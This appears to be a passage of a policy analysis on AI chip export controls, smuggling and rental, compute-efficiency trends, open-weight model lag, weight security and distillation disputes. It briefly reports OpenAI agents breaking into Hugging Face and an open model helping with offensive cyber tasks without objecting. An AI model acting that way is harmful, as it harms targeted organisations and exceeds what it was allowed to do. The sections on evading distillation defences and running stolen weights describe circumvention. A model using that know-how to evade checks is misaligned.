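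BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It now reads the 2023 rule as covering any chip exported for a data centre in which a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", and BIS's earlier guidance gives reason to doubt them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported that in May 2025 BIS described renting out chips to train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military or weapons uses. A red flag is a reason for a seller to investigate, so BIS is unlikely to have used the term for something that had been illegal for a year and a half.

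It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese AI training, but investors expected it to matter. On 17 November, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction fell by nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persists. Both reactions show that people thought Chinese companies were renting a lot of computing power in the region, but they don't establish how much was being rented.

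### Smuggled and rented chips

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2025 its researchers estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide, and the middle figure uncertain, because the researchers relied on reported deals and their own judgement about how much smuggling those reports miss.

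DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Even 10,000 smuggled chips, the low estimate, would fill nearly five clusters of that size, and 140,000 would fill about 68, if the buyers could bring them together. But the chips may be scattered among many small buyers, and would then add more to China's inference capacity than to its largest training runs.

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted processors had reached China in three months. Such evidence covers only the deals that reporters could find, so it gives a minimum rather than a total. A contract also does not always prove delivery.

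Prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof, so they establish fewer cases. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged four people over exports that included 400 Nvidia A100s. Agents stopped two further shipments in the same case, one of them containing 50 H200s. In December, the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The same day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

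If those chips cost about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300, or less than 4% of CNAS's middle estimate for 2024. In a much larger case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, in March 2026. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in a scheme to supply China, and that more than $500 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If prosecutors prove this, the total smuggled in 2025 was large, and the authorities missed most of the shipments at the time.

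The case of Megaspeed is less certain. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The $12 billion is the value of all the deals, so it does not belong in a total for smuggling.

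As with nuclear trafficking, nobody knows how many smuggled shipments succeeded, and BIS has had few people to find out. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Chips are easier to investigate than grams of uranium, because Nvidia's sales are known and a large cluster is hard to run in complete secrecy. Some proposals would also require chips to report their location.

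Rental may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, and most of it broke no rule that BIS was enforcing. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a panel discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that the Chinese company ByteDance was a top customer of several US cloud providers, and that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. These are an industry analyst's claims, and his figures do not separate Chinese customers from others. A company that can rent legally has little reason to pay a smuggler, so the new rule could push some demand towards the black market or Huawei.

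### Slower models or faster substitution

One way to judge the controls is to compare how much computing power Chinese and American developers use for training. For a model of the usual kind, a rough formula is:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data**

DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and used 37 billion of its parameters, essentially the model's weights, for each one. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, works out to about 3.0 × 10²⁴. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than eleven times DeepSeek's figure. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in the same month as Kimi K2. That is roughly 170 times Kimi K2's figure, although xAI did not publish a total and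 the estimate could be well off. None of these models is still at the frontier, and developers have since become more secretive about training.

Epoch AI's spring 2025 count of AI supercomputers put about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners may have been especially unlikely to disclose their machines. The count also goes by where machines are located, so China's share leaves out computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

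These gaps and the developers' own complaints fit the claim that the controls slow Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power and left little for research. People who want the controls lifted have some reason to exaggerate, but DeepSeek also worked hard to get more from the H800's slow links, which it would be unlikely to do if better chips had been easy to get.

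DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally before the October 2023 revision. Its success is therefore evidence about the gap in the 2022 rule more than about the stricter rule that followed, and it does not support the claim, common in early 2025, that the controls failed. V3 also shows that a developer can do well with much less computing power than its American rivals. It matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many tests with less than a tenth of the training operations. A shortage of chips therefore leads to a smaller shortage of capability, at least for a developer that follows others closely.

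Opponents of the controls argue that they help China in the long run by giving Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang made this argument as Nvidia's chief executive in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the incentive he described is real. A Chinese cloud company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips is forced to adapt its software to Huawei's, which helps Huawei improve. It would have little reason to do so if it could buy from Nvidia.

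But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 also suggests that it will protect Huawei's market even when Washington allows sales. The argument that the controls pushed China to replace foreign chips is strongest for chip design and software, where Chinese engineers mainly needed customers. It is weaker for EUV lithography and HBM, where China has money and demand but still lacks machines and experience.

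The two claims can both be true over different periods. Controls may leave Chinese developers short of computing power for five years and also end their need for Nvidia sooner. People who expect the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within those five years will probably think the tradeoff worthwhile, while those who expect them in twenty years will worry more about the Chinese chip industry that the controls helped create.

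Comparing China before and after 2022 cannot settle the dispute, because other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and set off a large rise in American spending. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while each of the largest US cloud companies spent more than that in 2025 alone. China would probably have trailed in computing power even without the controls. But Alibaba may have planned to spend less partly because it could not buy the chips, so subtracting the effect of spending would understate the effect of the controls.

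Some comparisons are more informative than the overall gap. If Chinese buyers pay much more than the American price for the same chip, the controls are making that chip harder to get, whatever else has changed. If buyers suddenly switch chips after a rule change, as they did from the H800 to the H20, they are responding to the rule. If rental by Chinese customers in Malaysia falls sharply after February 2027 while rental by other customers keeps growing, the November rule will be the most likely reason. Such evidence can show that a control cost Chinese companies money or closed one route. To estimate how many months it delayed their best models, an analyst still has to assume how many chips they would otherwise have bought and how well they would have used them.

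## Measurements of what it costs to copy, run and match a model

Someone who wants to misuse a powerful model can avoid the cost of training by copying one, or by waiting for another developer to publish a similarly capable one. The size of the file determines the cost of copying and running a model. The wait is harder to measure, and estimates from people who test models differ by several months.

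### Copying the file

A model with 2 trillion parameters, or weights, is roughly the scale of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in late July 2026. A model's file size depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight, and 16 has long been common. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing the weights at lower precision. The software splits them into small groups, keeps one scale factor for each group, and rounds each weight to one of a few multiples of that factor (at most 16 with 4 bits). Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts both the file size and the memory needed by about 75%, according to Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025).

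**2 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 1 terabyte**

**8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2 hours 13 minutes**

The file can be sent in an afternoon over a 1-gigabit connection, which many homes and most offices can buy. At 16 bits per weight, it would take almost nine hours.

People can download Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights and avoid the loss of quality that rounding can cause. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company prepared it for 4-bit weights during the later stages of training, so the 4-bit file is the finished model. Featherless AI's *How to run Kimi K3 locally* gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download at the same speed. Four bits per parameter would come to 1.4 terabytes. Much of the difference is scale factors, and Moonshot also left some parts at higher precision,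 as the inventory in *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* confirms.

The first download matters less than the ones that follow. If everyone who has the file passes it to one new person at 1 gigabit per second, the number of copies doubles every 2 hours 13 minutes, so one copy becomes 1,024 in just over 22 hours. Most people instead download from a large hosting site, and The National Law Review reports more than a billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family of models. That figure overstates the number of people, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

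### Running it

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, with some room for the text it is processing. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard eight-chip server has 1,128. The 1-terabyte model would barely fit in one server but fits comfortably in two. Two servers are also enough to hold Kimi K3 on its own, with about 700 gigabytes to spare.

Sixteen H200s are a tiny amount of computing power by the standards of export control. On the TPP measure, each one counts for 15,832:

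**16 × 15,832 ≈ 253,000 TPP**

**253,000 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 2.1%**

The 12 million is the threshold in the US remote-access rule of November 2026. A customer could therefore run 47 such systems in one data centre before reaching it, and customers from outside the countries the rule covers do not count towards it.

The figure of sixteen chips is calculated from memory size, and a model that fits in memory may still run slowly. Yotta Labs (2026), an infrastructure vendor, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3. Sixty-four H200s would still be only 8.4% of the threshold.

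A threshold set for large clusters therefore does almost nothing about small-scale use of a finished model. A government could lower the threshold to sixteen chips, but would then have to examine a great many universities, hospitals and ordinary companies to find a few criminals.

The cost is modest for an organised group. In 2025, specialist cloud companies typically charged $2 to $4 an hour for an H200, and the largest clouds often charged more. Prices have since changed. At $4 each, the sixteen chips cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day and $46,000 a month. Buying the two servers would probably cost more than half a million dollars.

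Many users would not rent chips, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. If one company closes a customer's account, the customer can use the same model through another. In its 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of one long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens. At the developers' list prices, it came to about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

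Smaller models need much less. The table assumes about 4 bits per parameter, except that Kimi K3's row uses its actual file size.

| Model | Parameters | File | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | 2 minutes | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 60 GB | 8 minutes | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
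| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | About 500 GB | A little over an hour | One server of eight H100s |
| Worked example | 2 trillion | 1 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes | Two servers of eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 3 hours 28 minutes | Two servers of eight H200s |

Someone with a single data-centre chip can run a better model than anyone had in early 2023. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released in August 2025 and runs on one such chip, scores 140.8, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. It is close to o3-mini (141.6), a closed model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but far behind GPT-5.5 (158).

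Serving many people is a different matter, because every additional user needs a share of some chip's time. On *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a page for a cut-down version of Kimi K2.6, the developer reports that four H200s produced 590 tokens a second in total, or about 51 million a day. Suppose that a million people each want 10,000 tokens a day, roughly 7,500 words:

**10¹⁰ tokens ÷ 5.1 × 10⁷ tokens per day ≈ 196 groups of four ≈ 784 chips**

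That is just above the US threshold of 758 H200s. A commercial operator with well-tuned software could get much more from each chip, but it would also need spare capacity for busy hours. This rough comparison suggests that the US threshold is about the right size to catch a mass service.

How much protection this gives depends on the crime. Breaking into one company may take a few agents a few days. A campaign that holds personal conversations with millions of people, or a state that wants to run hundreds of thousands of agents at once, needs a data centre, which governments have some chance of finding.

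### Matching it with less compute

An outsider who cannot get a copy could try to train an equivalent model. The compute needed to do this falls every year, as developers find better designs, data and training methods.

In Epoch AI's table of models, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126, while DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scores 133. DeepSeek V3 scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell at least 2.8-fold a year.

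The estimate depends heavily on which two models are compared. Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, was trained with 4.3 × 10²³ operations and scores 119.5, within the margin of error of the 121.8 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It used about 49 times less compute than GPT-4 and came out fifteen months after GPT-4's first release, which is equivalent to a 21-fold fall each year. But Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly on the outputs of a larger model (distillation), and the operation count excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

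Published estimates vary just as much, for similar reasons. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a little under a 3-fold reduction per year. They measured how well language models predict text, over a period that ended in 2023. Ho and others later used benchmark scores instead and estimated a reduction of about 6-fold per year. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements from the last stages of training, which can make a model much better at solving problems but not much better at predicting text.

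Aaron Scher's estimate, from late 2025, is far higher, at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. He looked at the cheapest model to reach each level, regardless of who made it. This is more relevant to regulators, since the first dangerous imitation will come from whoever can make it most cheaply. But it is also the estimate most likely to mislead, because the cheapest models often learn from stronger ones, and some developers tune small models so closely to the benchmarks that their scores overstate their abilities.

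Moonshot AI claims that the design of its recent model, Kimi K3, scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this figure. It is near the low estimate, as one would expect, because it counts gains from design changes but not from using other developers' models as teachers.

These rates determine how long a fixed threshold stays useful. The second column below shows how soon a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, the European Union's threshold, would take a tenth as many. The third shows how soon a training run that needs 758 H100s today, the size at which the US rule applies, could be done with sixteen in the same number of days.

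| Yearly fall in compute | From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations | From 758 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 42 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 26 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 11 months |

Based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, 758 H100s would need nearly five months to repeat V3's main training run. If the compute needed to match V3 falls 6-fold a year from its release, 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time by early 2027. If it falls 3-fold a year, they could not do so until mid-2028.

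I would not put much weight on the exact dates, because some improvements may help only in very large training runs, and people with sixteen chips would then gain less than the average. But the direction is hard to dispute. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same ability has to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut brings in more harmless projects.

### How far open models trail closed ones

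Most people who would misuse a model will never train one, so the important number for them is how long it will take someone to publish weights that match today's best closed model.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. Under a less lenient test, which required the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

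Two other problems suggest that four months is an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot practise on. And the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of the open model.

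yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another composite index and a simpler method. He took an open model's score and looked up when a closed model first reached it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind by this measure. But it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, and a lag in months does not show how large that difference is in practice.

For assessing misuse risk, a test of the dangerous skill itself is more useful than a composite of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. AISI tested models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also ran them ten times on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

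On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of models from most of 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall because it cannot keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. But a determined attacker would try to get the most out of the open models, and AISI made no special effort to do so.

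The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), seems more pessimistic about open models. The National Law Review reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, and in July judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a model released about six months earlier. That model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February and GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so the gap between releases is a little over four months. This accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between the British and American figures for GLM-5.2. In its own assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

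Two newer results suggest that the gap remains. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, including a test built on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber-only version of its index.

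| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General benchmarks, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a general index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months as reported, 4 by release dates |
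| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The size of the gap measured for Kimi K3 depends heavily on the test. The joint cyber evaluation found a wide gap, but Moonshot AI reports nearly equal scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work: 88.3 for Kimi K3, 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For a criminal, however, the gap that matters may be smaller than the gap in skill, because closed models often refuse dangerous work or pass it to a weaker model. In Moonshot's own coding test, which includes some security tasks, OpenAI's safeguards intervened in 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 tasks. Kimi K3 helped the government testers with offensive work without objecting. A somewhat weaker model that always cooperates can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that may refuse and report the account.

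The lag also depends on whether developers keep publishing their best weights. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and *Model Panic*, in which the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues for open models, reports signs that Beijing may restrict foreign access to the most advanced ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the lag would probably grow, even if they remained just as skilled.

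### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay of four to eight months is useful if defenders get a powerful model first and use the time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

How much defenders gain from a delay depends on how fast they install fixes. Suppose a program's users install a fix at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining unprotected machines get it every two months. After a four-month delay, 25% of the machines are still exposed, and after eight months about 6%. If the machines instead belong to hospitals with old equipment, and protecting half of them takes a year, 79% are still exposed after four months and 63% after eight. Doubling the delay therefore cuts the number of exposed machines by about three quarters in the first group but only about a fifth in the second.

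The clearest attempt to use such a lead began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to a small number of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in important software first. Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for decades.

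Early access to the model helps most with old, custom-built software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser gets the fix, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. A company with its own custom software gets no such benefit unless it has access to the model or hires someone who does.

R Street Institute argues that the restriction failed within weeks. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, obtained comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese developer Sakana AI later claimed that a system of coordinated models matched Mythos. If that is right, defenders have less time than the lag between individual models suggests, because a skilled team can combine weaker models into a stronger system.

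This objection is serious, but the evidence for it is weaker than R Street suggests. The security firms had a much easier search than Mythos did, because Anthropic had already announced that particular programs contained serious flaws. Finding a known kind of flaw is also only part of an attack, and Mythos could chain several steps together on its own. Sakana was describing its own product. The open models that the British and American institutes have tested since then still trail the best closed models. I think Glasswing gave defenders some time against attackers with ordinary skills, but much less against expert teams, who were already dangerous.

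Early access can also leave out defenders who need it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both went offline worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review. A hospital in Germany or Brazil therefore could not use Mythos 5 to check its systems, although it would face the same attackers as those institutions once a comparable open model appeared.

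Open models can fill some of that gap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

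## Attempts to keep weights from leaving the developer

An unreleased model is the closest thing in AI to guarded nuclear material. Its developer keeps a limited number of copies on known servers and decides who may use them. The developer loses this control once one copy gets out, so developers try to prevent theft, and since 2025 the American and Chinese governments have tried to control what developers send abroad. A rival can also copy much of what a model can do by querying it, without obtaining the weights.

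### Guarding the file

A model in internal testing may exist in only a few copies, but a popular service needs many, and a thief has to steal only one. If one copy takes sixteen chips, a service on 5,000 chips holds about 300 copies, often in data centres that belong to a cloud company.

The size of the file helps the defender. A 1-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, but a developer can cap the data that leaves the servers where it keeps the weights. With a cap of 1 megabit per second:

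**8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days**

That gives security staff three months to notice. This is a rare case in which the amount a thief must move protects a model, as it protects plutonium. A low cap is harder to keep on servers that answer customers. A service that produces 10 billion tokens a day sends out about 40 gigabytes of text, at roughly four bytes a token, so its ordinary traffic adds up to the size of the file every 25 days.

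*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of protection by the type of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
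| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a thief who stole one for $1 million would spend less than 1% of that. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach security level 5 at the time, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. They set their attack budgets before AI models could do much of a hacker's work, so $1 million probably buys a stronger attack now.

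Developers do not claim to be near RAND's level 5. Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4.6 under it in February 2026. The measures include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic says they should stop most criminal groups, but does not claim they would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. This is roughly RAND's level 3, except that level 3 covers some insiders that Anthropic excludes. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for particular dangerous abilities but does not claim to meet them, and OpenAI describes its security requirements in its own terms. Outsiders can check very little of what developers say about their security.

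Insiders are a serious omission. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The files were not model weights, but Ding's job already gave him access to what he copied, just as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks had access to the bacteria through his work.

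No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model from its servers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice such a theft, or might notice and prefer to keep quiet.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known loss of weights followed a limited release to researchers, not a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. By mid-March, programmers had the smallest one running on an ordinary laptop.

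Vetting the recipients was not enough because every one of them had to keep the file private. Suppose a developer shares weights with 1,000 people and each has a 99.9% chance of never leaking them:

**P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

In January 2024, an employee of an early Mistral AI customer similarly leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. These cases are good evidence that a widely shared file is hard to keep secret, but much weaker evidence that weights will leak from a developer that keeps them on its own servers. The LLaMA leak did no known catastrophic harm, and Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download in July 2023.

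### Copying the ability without the file

Even perfect security around the weights would not stop distillation, because a distiller needs only answers from the service the developer sells. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the terms of most commercial services forbid customers from using the outputs to build a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other data attached to the requests, and that other companies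 had seen some of the same activity.

Later accusations involved many more exchanges. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a Reuters report on radio station WDEZ's site. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

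On 12 October Anthropic reported that it had largely closed this route. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Claude writes this reasoning before an answer, and it is especially useful for training. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. Anthropic put its rate of false alarms below 0.1%.

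If a 90% cut applied equally to exchanges, it would still leave 15 million of the 151 million in a campaign the size of Alibaba's, about as many as the three companies in the February report made in total. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. A distiller who wants one narrow skill may need even fewer, since 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to improve a model.

Anthropic expects a long contest in which it and the distillers keep adapting to each other. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around its new defences, and that distillers spread their traffic over several providers. Later in October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and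 Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this report relies largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms it. If the report is true, controls on distillation have the same weakness as DNA screening, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another.

Uren doubts that governments can close the market through which distillers get access. The resellers in that market also serve Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who cannot officially buy American AI services. Demand from these customers keeps the resellers in business, which makes a crackdown on distillers harder.

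### Who disputes the accusations

The American government has adopted most of the developers' claims. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* lists six companies that the agencies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

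China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in a state newspaper, reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also complained of a double standard. This complaint has some force, because Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement affects Anthropic's standing to complain, but it is not evidence about whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic alleges.

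Some researchers outside the Chinese government object too. In July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, several called such claims "political" or "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July.

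The joke is a good answer to the claim that Kimi K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, because a developer could not do all the training for such a large model in two weeks. It is weak against the broader accusation, since a developer can add another model's outputs late in training, and Anthropic's February complaint concerned older versions of Claude. Fable 5 had also been available before 1 July, when it returned after a shutdown. None of this shows that Moonshot used Fable 5. The developers making the accusations have described their evidence but have not published the account records that would let outsiders check it, and they would benefit commercially from restrictions on their rivals.

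### How far imitation reaches

The number of exchanges says little about how much a student model learned. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open model Olmo 3, estimated the amount of text in the February case. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot, this gives:

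**16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens**

Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data to teach it to follow instructions, so this amount is substantial. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the last stages of training, but he expects almost no effect from DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

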